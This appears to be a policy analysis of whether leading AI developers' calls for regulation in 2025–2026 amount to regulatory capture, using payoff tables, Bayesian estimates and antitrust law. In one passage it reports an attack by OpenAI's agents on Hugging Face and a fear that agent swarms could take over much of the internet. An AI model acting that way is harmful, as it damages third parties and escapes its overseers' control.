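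In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a postponement that November. This sequence is consistent with industry influence, but the Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. It had also been moving toward lighter regulation before the letter. In February 2025, soon after Vice President JD Vance attacked regulation at the AI summit in Paris, it decided to withdraw a proposed law on AI liability, a move that Verfassungsblog (2025) criticized.

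The late standards can justify a delay only until companies have had time to apply them. If a standard appeared at the end of 2026 and companies needed six months to apply it, its lateness would explain a postponement to the middle of 2027 but not the remaining months of the delay. An investigator would also check whether companies had slowed the work, since their employees sit on the committees that write the standards. Proof that they had would be stronger evidence of intent than the letter, which openly asks for something companies may have needed.

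### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

A promise like this could replace a law if legislators decided they no longer needed one, or if companies cited it to argue against one. The AI Now Institute sees an earlier example of cooperation without law in the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Its *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts them with the technology industry's fight against SB 1047.

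Two months after the accord, Trahan was still adding duties to her bill, so the accord had not ended the effort to legislate. Beginning with an accord can also be innocent, because a president can arrange one in weeks, while an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. The accord might even lead to a law. SB 53, for example, turned commitments that companies had already made into legal duties. To show that the accord was a substitute for legislation, critics would need evidence that the companies offered it in return for a promise not to legislate, or that particular legislators dropped a bill because of it.

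### Safety techniques as a defense against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can ward off oversight with the same techniques they present as protecting privacy, fairness or safety. They build on law professor Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between mechanisms of avoidance, which keep a company's conduct outside the reach of an existing law, and mechanisms of change, which influence what the law will be. Wu thought of change mainly as lobbying, but Yew and Judge say companies can also use technology to influence the law.

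Their examples of avoidance include encryption. In 2018 Google and Mastercard matched encrypted data sets so that Google could learn whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Neither company saw the other's customer records in readable form. Privacy laws generally apply to data that identify a person, and companies can argue that encrypted data do not. Google learned more about its users while describing the system as protecting them.

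Yew and Judge include model evaluations among their examples of change. Developers promise to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Yew and Judge argue that such promises make the companies look like the technical authorities and direct attention toward voluntary standards. Companies have also cited the immaturity of the tests in debates about legislation. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, Anthropic called the "nascency" of the field a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

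Yew and Judge say they do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people. They show that a technique can have a second use, but not that a company adopted it for that use or that a rule changed as a result. Google's 2021 comments on the draft AI Act come closest to evidence of intent. Google wrote that techniques which keep data on users' own devices would make it hard to show compliance with the draft's dataset requirements. But the final act contains no explicit exemption for such techniques, so Google's argument did not clearly succeed.

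Companies had more success with open-source software. Google asked for the act to exclude it, and the act partly exempts it. Many university researchers and independent programmers also wanted an exemption, so the partial exemption is weak evidence of Google's influence.

The evidence on evaluations is mixed. Voluntary safety frameworks did not prevent California, New York and Illinois from passing laws, and those laws now require large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. Regulators would also have had little basis for stricter rules without workable tests. But developers still choose the risk thresholds in their frameworks.

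A developer can honestly claim that the science is too young for binding rules, but that claim can't hold forever. The developer should be able to say what a mature test would look like and accept binding rules once one exists. It should also describe its tests the same way to everyone. Anthropic says in its safety policy that its evaluations provide "strong evidence" of a model's skill, and OpenAI calls its own "science-backed" in its framework. If a company used such results to reassure the public while telling legislators that the same tests were too immature to support a law, the charge that it uses safety research to avoid oversight would become much more convincing.

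## What it proves when leading companies ask for regulation

In September 2026 the two leading AI developers asked for binding rules on their own industry, and many opponents treated the request itself as proof of capture. According to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The article cites Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit as a long-standing answer. But bankruptcy is the wrong standard, because a company that asks for a rule surely expects to survive it, and companies also survive most rules that protect the public.

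### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle, who had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government, described in a 1983 article how bootleggers and Baptists both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The two groups didn't have to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, while the bootleggers stood to profit from the ban and could quietly reward a helpful vote.

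The theory explains why such a law passes, but not whether it is good. The benefit of closing the shops depended on whether it reduced drunken violence, not on the bootleggers' profits or the Baptists' sincerity. A supporter's profit therefore doesn't prove that the danger is imaginary or the rule is bad, but it is a good reason to check both.

At some point the two groups want different things. A serious police effort against illegal sellers would have pleased the Baptists and ruined the bootleggers. An investigator can learn more from provisions that divide the groups than from the ones both supported.

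Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a newsletter hostile to the campaign for AI safety laws, offers the meat inspection law of 1906 as a warning. The large Chicago meatpackers had backed federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. Senator Albert Beveridge wanted the packers to pay for inspection, but they fought successfully to keep the Treasury paying. The newsletter cites the economist Patrick Newman, who argues that the law also extended compliance duties to the packers' smaller competitors. The packers' support for inspection reveals little about their motives, since honest and scheming packers alike had reason to want it. Their fight over who would pay reveals more. Even so, the law may have made meat safer for the public.

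Yandle's two groups were different people, but in AI one executive can belong to both. Dario Amodei may believe everything he says about the danger and still run a company that would profit from the rule he proposes.

### Why a company might want a rule

Each possible reason for wanting a rule predicts something else about the company's behavior.

| Reason for wanting a rule | What we would also expect |
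|---|---|
| The company believes the danger is real | It takes precautions before any law requires them |
| It already pays for precautions and its rivals don't | It asks for its own practices as the minimum for its closest rivals |
| It wants one predictable standard | It accepts a strict national rule as well as a lax one |
| Customers distrust its product | It wants test results that outsiders can check |
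| It wants to burden its rivals | It resists exemptions for small firms |
| It wants to head off a harsher law | It loses interest when the harsher bill fails |
| It wants protection from lawsuits | It asks that compliance count as a defense in court |
| It wants to limit competition with its rivals | It asks for antitrust relief broader than safety requires |

Binding rivals to precautions can be both self-serving and good for the public. Suppose two developers could each delay a model by three months to make it safer. A delay costs the developer $50 million, plus $150 million in sales lost to its rival if the rival doesn't delay too. Each delay also reduces each company's expected losses from a disaster by $40 million. The table shows the result for one developer.

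| | Rival delays | Rival doesn't delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Company delays** | +$30 million | −$160 million |
| **Company doesn't delay** | +$190 million | 0 |

Each company earns more by not delaying, whatever its rival does. So neither delays, although each would be $30 million better off if both did. A law that makes both wait helps them and everyone else a disaster would have hurt.

Suppose instead that a delay has no safety benefit but saves each company $50 million in rushed spending if both wait, while a company that waits alone loses $100 million. The companies still want a law that makes both wait, and they can still complain of a dangerous race, but the public gets only a later product. We can't tell from a company's request for a law which of the two situations it is in.

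### How much an endorsement proves

Bayes' rule shows how much a company's support for a rule should change the estimated probability that the rule is captured. Suppose that of every 100 proposed rules, 20 are captured and 80 are sound. If a company backs 80 percent of the captured rules and 50 percent of the sound ones, it backs 16 captured rules and 40 sound ones. Its support therefore raises the probability of capture only from 20 percent to 16 in 56, or about 29 percent.

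The answer depends on the assumptions, all of them invented here.

| Share of captured rules it backs | Share of sound rules it backs | Probability of capture, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 29% | 62% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% | 50% | 17% | 44% |

The second row describes a company that praises every popular rule to protect its reputation, so its support is not evidence either way. The third row describes a company that fights nearly every sound rule, so its sudden enthusiasm for one should alarm us. In the fourth row, other groups, such as auditors or a competing industry, obtained most of the captured rules, so the company's support is mildly reassuring.

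A second leading company's endorsement adds less evidence than it seems to. If OpenAI's support were independent of Anthropic's and equally informative, it would raise the probability of capture from 29 percent to 39. But a barrier that protects one leading company probably protects the other too, so counting both endorsements mostly counts the same evidence twice. Support from a company that is behind the leaders would be evidence against capture. If such a company would back 20 percent of the rules that the leaders had captured and 50 percent of the sound ones, its support would lower the probability from 29 percent to about 14.

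The details of a company's support can be more informative than the support itself. Suppose a company would accept a provision that costs it more than it costs its rivals in 10 percent of the captured rules it backs and 30 percent of the sound ones. If it accepts such a provision, the chance that the rule is captured falls from 29 percent to 12. Suppose instead that it would lobby in private against what it says in public for 40 percent of the captured rules and 10 percent of the sound ones. If it does so, the chance rises from 29 percent to 62.

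A company gives up almost nothing by supporting a measure that has little chance of passing. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* compares AI companies with the oil producers that called for an effective climate agreement before the Paris talks of 2015. Many of them also backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to impose, while still lobbying against laws they disliked. The comparison doesn't show that AI companies are doing the same, but it is a reason to give more weight to their positions on bills that could pass.

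### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which he said had sped up progress since the summer. The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

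Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second were "legally challenging, and will require government support".

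He also wanted a law. The American Conservative quotes him as saying that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective way to slow progress, since it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he also said laws take time, so companies should set voluntary standards together in the meantime.

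OpenAI had already asked for legislation on September 9, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, as Malone News recounts. After Amodei's essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to the supporters. Musk and Hassabis run companies that many observers placed behind the two leaders, so their support is some evidence that the plan isn't meant to protect those leaders, though an established company in third place can still gain from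 a barrier against newcomers.

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei turned the idea into five principles for a statute in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table below summarizes them, based on Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The last column lists questions the principles leave open.

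| Principle | What it would require | What a bill would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally; disclosure of serious incidents | Who audits the assessment, and what makes it inadequate |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by agencies or licensed outside bodies; government power to block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable | Whether a company may go ahead while officials decide, and how it can appeal |
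| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Who licenses, assigns and pays the evaluators |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before a significantly more capable model may help build later ones | More capable than whose models |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without adequate safety and security | Where the thresholds lie, and who can change them |

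Amodei prefers thresholds of this kind to limits on computation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions, that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

Some critics think the principles ask for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, repeated his call for a ban. It also reports that Amodei's proposal contains more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Casar-Sanders bill appeared a week before Amodei's first essay, so he may have wanted to prevent stricter regulation. But he had asked the Senate for testing and audits in 2023, long before the bill.

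### The cartel charge and antitrust law

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, answered the September essay the next day in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, because the two of them are the frontier and need nobody's permission. He wrote that they should stop pretending that antitrust law "has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit output or competition so that all of them earn more.

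Companies that agree with each other to slow AI development do face a legal risk, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could regard a joint promise to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Good intentions might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The law firm says an existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, so it thinks companies need to involve the government and may need a new exemption.

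Sacks is right that one company can slow down alone without breaking antitrust law. But he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is for the two companies "to agree not to build it", and such an agreement would expose them to a lawsuit.

How much relief Amodei wanted is less clear. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes his view that it would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable these discussions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes his request as one for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits. Mediation and a waiver carry different risks, because an official who attends can stop a conversation about prices or customers, while a broad waiver would make that conversation lawful.

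The charge of regulatory capture is plausible because, if racing is expensive, two leading developers can profit by agreeing to release new models less often, whether or not the models are dangerous. They would lose customers to any capable rival outside the agreement, so they would want a law that bound the rival too. A narrow antitrust exemption would make it harder to profit this way, for example if it covered only safety measures, required the companies to publish what they agree, and expired after a year or two.

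The charge fits the second part of the plan less well. Under the November principles, an agency would set the thresholds, so the companies would not have to agree with each other. A limit on computation would resemble a cartel's production quota, because a company could do nothing to escape it, but Amodei's preferred thresholds would let a company proceed once its safety and security were good enough. These differences weaken the charge only if the agency sets the requirements independently. If it copied them from the leading companies, the law would enforce the agreement that antitrust law forbids.

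### The moat charge, premise by premise

The other accusation is that the law would protect the leaders from competition. Sacks had made it before either essay. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recalls that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he called federal testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture". The full argument has five premises:

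1. Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead of their rivals.
2. They could slow down without a law, so they must want the law for another purpose.
3. The law would burden their rivals or keep them behind.
4. The public would gain too little to justify this.
5. The companies know it and intend it.

The first premise was stronger in September than in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18 and claims first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents. In the same report, Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

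The first premise also conflicts with the third. If nobody else is near the frontier, a rule limited to frontier companies binds almost no one except the two that asked for it. Sacks complains that those companies want evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". That would be a serious objection if the law set its threshold well below the frontier.

The second premise, that the leading companies could slow down alone, ignores what they would lose by waiting while a rival continues. It would be more persuasive if they had a large and growing advantage, as Sacks says they claim, because they could then delay and still stay ahead. He adds that they already have good reason to be careful, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits and customers avoid unpredictable models. Those reasons may well justify some caution, but less than the public needs, because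 a company counts only the losses it expects to bear. Amodei replies, in Diario TI's summary, that one company that ignores voluntary standards could endanger everyone.

**Would the limits keep the current leaders ahead?** Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A critic can read this as an admission that the leaders would stay ahead. It also describes how, in the first version of the delay example, a law removes the penalty for caution.

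The speed limit could preserve the leader's advantage or erode it, depending on what triggers it. Suppose that each new generation of models takes six months to build, that a follower is four months behind the leader, and that the limit adds two and a half months to a generation. If every company has to wait after improving on its own last model, the follower stays four months behind, at least until someone finds a faster method. If the wait applies only after a model that beats everyone else's, only the leader waits. Its lead shrinks to a month and a half after one generation, and after the next the follower is a month ahead. Anthropic's own voluntary rule covers a new model that "advances the frontier", which sounds closer to the second version, but a statute could adopt the first.

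**Are small developers exempt?** Amodei says that Anthropic has supported only rules that apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Sacks replied that the company's lobbyists were asking for something else. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he said that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations. He puts today's leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times as much, and says the lower figure would cover "as many smaller models and companies as possible".

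The low threshold is the best evidence for the charge that leading companies want regulation to keep out competitors. It is set at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the House's FRONTIER Act and a failed Utah bill also use 10^26. Many startups could afford a training run of 10^25 operations, so an incumbent that feared efficient rivals catching up would want a threshold about this low.

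Someone who cared only about safety might also choose the lower threshold, since cheaply trained models can match much larger ones and the EU already uses that figure. To tell this motive from a wish to burden smaller competitors, an investigator would look at the rest of the draft. If it exempts companies with little revenue from the expensive duties, as California does, the low threshold does them little harm. Sacks also infers that a startup which fine-tunes an open model of this size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". In 2024 Anthropic asked California to spare cheap adaptations. If its federal draft drops that protection, Anthropic should explain why.

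Townhall noticed in September that Amodei had said nothing about product liability, and Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes" it. Amodei answers both in his second essay, where he writes that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that wanted a law to shield it from lawsuits would be unlikely to say this, so the omission in September is now weak evidence that Anthropic wants such a shield. His position is still milder than strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. Any clause on lawsuits in the text that Anthropic gives to Congress would be better evidence than either essay.

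The fourth premise, that the public would gain enough, is the hardest to judge in advance. Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first three would have much force. He says a company could satisfy a duty to assess risk without revealing much, and he accuses Anthropic of writing one framework to comply with SB 53 and another that it actually follows. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, because a data center looks the same whether its AI is training a successor or answering questions. Evaluators inside an American company could check whether it was observing a waiting period, but nobody could check a Chinese laboratory that refused to let evaluators in.

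The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei says a lot about making AI trustworthy but doesn't address how to make the regulator trustworthy. He fears that incumbents will write the rules and "close the club". Any agency with the power to block a model would face this danger, even if Anthropic had never asked for one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more regulation but also thinks the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. He agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race and points out that Anthropic is winning it. Karpf's objection is a good reason for Congress to draft its own bill, even if Amodei's motives are pure.

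### Conduct and private lobbying

The fifth premise, intent, depends on how the companies behave when no law compels them. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If it was four months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up about a third of its lead. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. Both steps put Anthropic at a disadvantage, if they are what they appear to be. A critic quoted by Hot Air suspects that Anthropic missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay. Training plans dated before the decision could settle whether the delay was deliberate, and an embedded evaluator could ask to see them.

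Other conduct is less impressive. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, says Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to assist research on later ones, with an exemption for safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The gap could mean that Anthropic is afraid to go further alone, or that it wants credit for a gesture that demands little of it. The second explanation would be more plausible if other leading developers adopted the same wait and Anthropic still refused to lengthen its own.

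Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the essay, Parekh reports. Investors might have expected the proposed rules to protect the company, or they might have welcomed its caution. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were volatile, so one morning's price is very weak evidence for either explanation.

The company's lobbying is a better test, and its record there is mixed. The draft bill that leaked in October would have the Commerce Department ask a judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk. Six weeks later, Amodei called for an agency to block models that were too capable for their safeguards, even without an imminent risk. Anthropic had therefore asked Congress privately for less than its chief executive later asked for publicly. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, said in October that the draft turned an older policy proposal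 into bill text, and that the ideas in the first pacing essay were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to put them into legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a circulated bill is a compromise, but thinks this one's terms were poor and that offering it as late as September was a bad sign.

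Cimino's explanation is reasonable for October. It will be less reasonable if Anthropic's lobbyists are still circulating the weaker text in the spring, after the essay set out the stronger version in some detail. The weaker blocking power and the low compute threshold also suggest different kinds of capture, since the weaker power would spare Anthropic a constraint and the low threshold could burden its rivals.

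### What only a bill can show

A flaw in a proposed rule is a reason to fix the rule, whoever proposed it. If the speed limit would freeze the ranking, Congress can define the frontier by the best model on the market. If a threshold of 10^25 operations catches harmless startups, Congress can raise it or add a revenue threshold. Congress can make both fixes without deciding what Amodei intended. Proving capture would first require showing that a rule has shifted, and the two essays have not yet shifted any.

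Hearings and drafts will provide evidence that essays can't. The FRONTIER Act is a useful baseline because its threshold of 10^26 was written before the dispute over Anthropic's draft. If a later version moved to 10^25, an investigator could ask who requested the change, what danger they cited, and whether they offered to exempt small companies. It would also be informative to see how Anthropic reacted if Congress proposed amendments to make only the leader wait under the speed limit, have a public body assign the evaluators, and state that compliance is no defense in court. A company that wanted safety would have little reason to oppose any of these, apart from the competitive disadvantage created by the first. If it wanted protection from competitors, it would oppose at least the first, because that amendment would help its rivals catch up.
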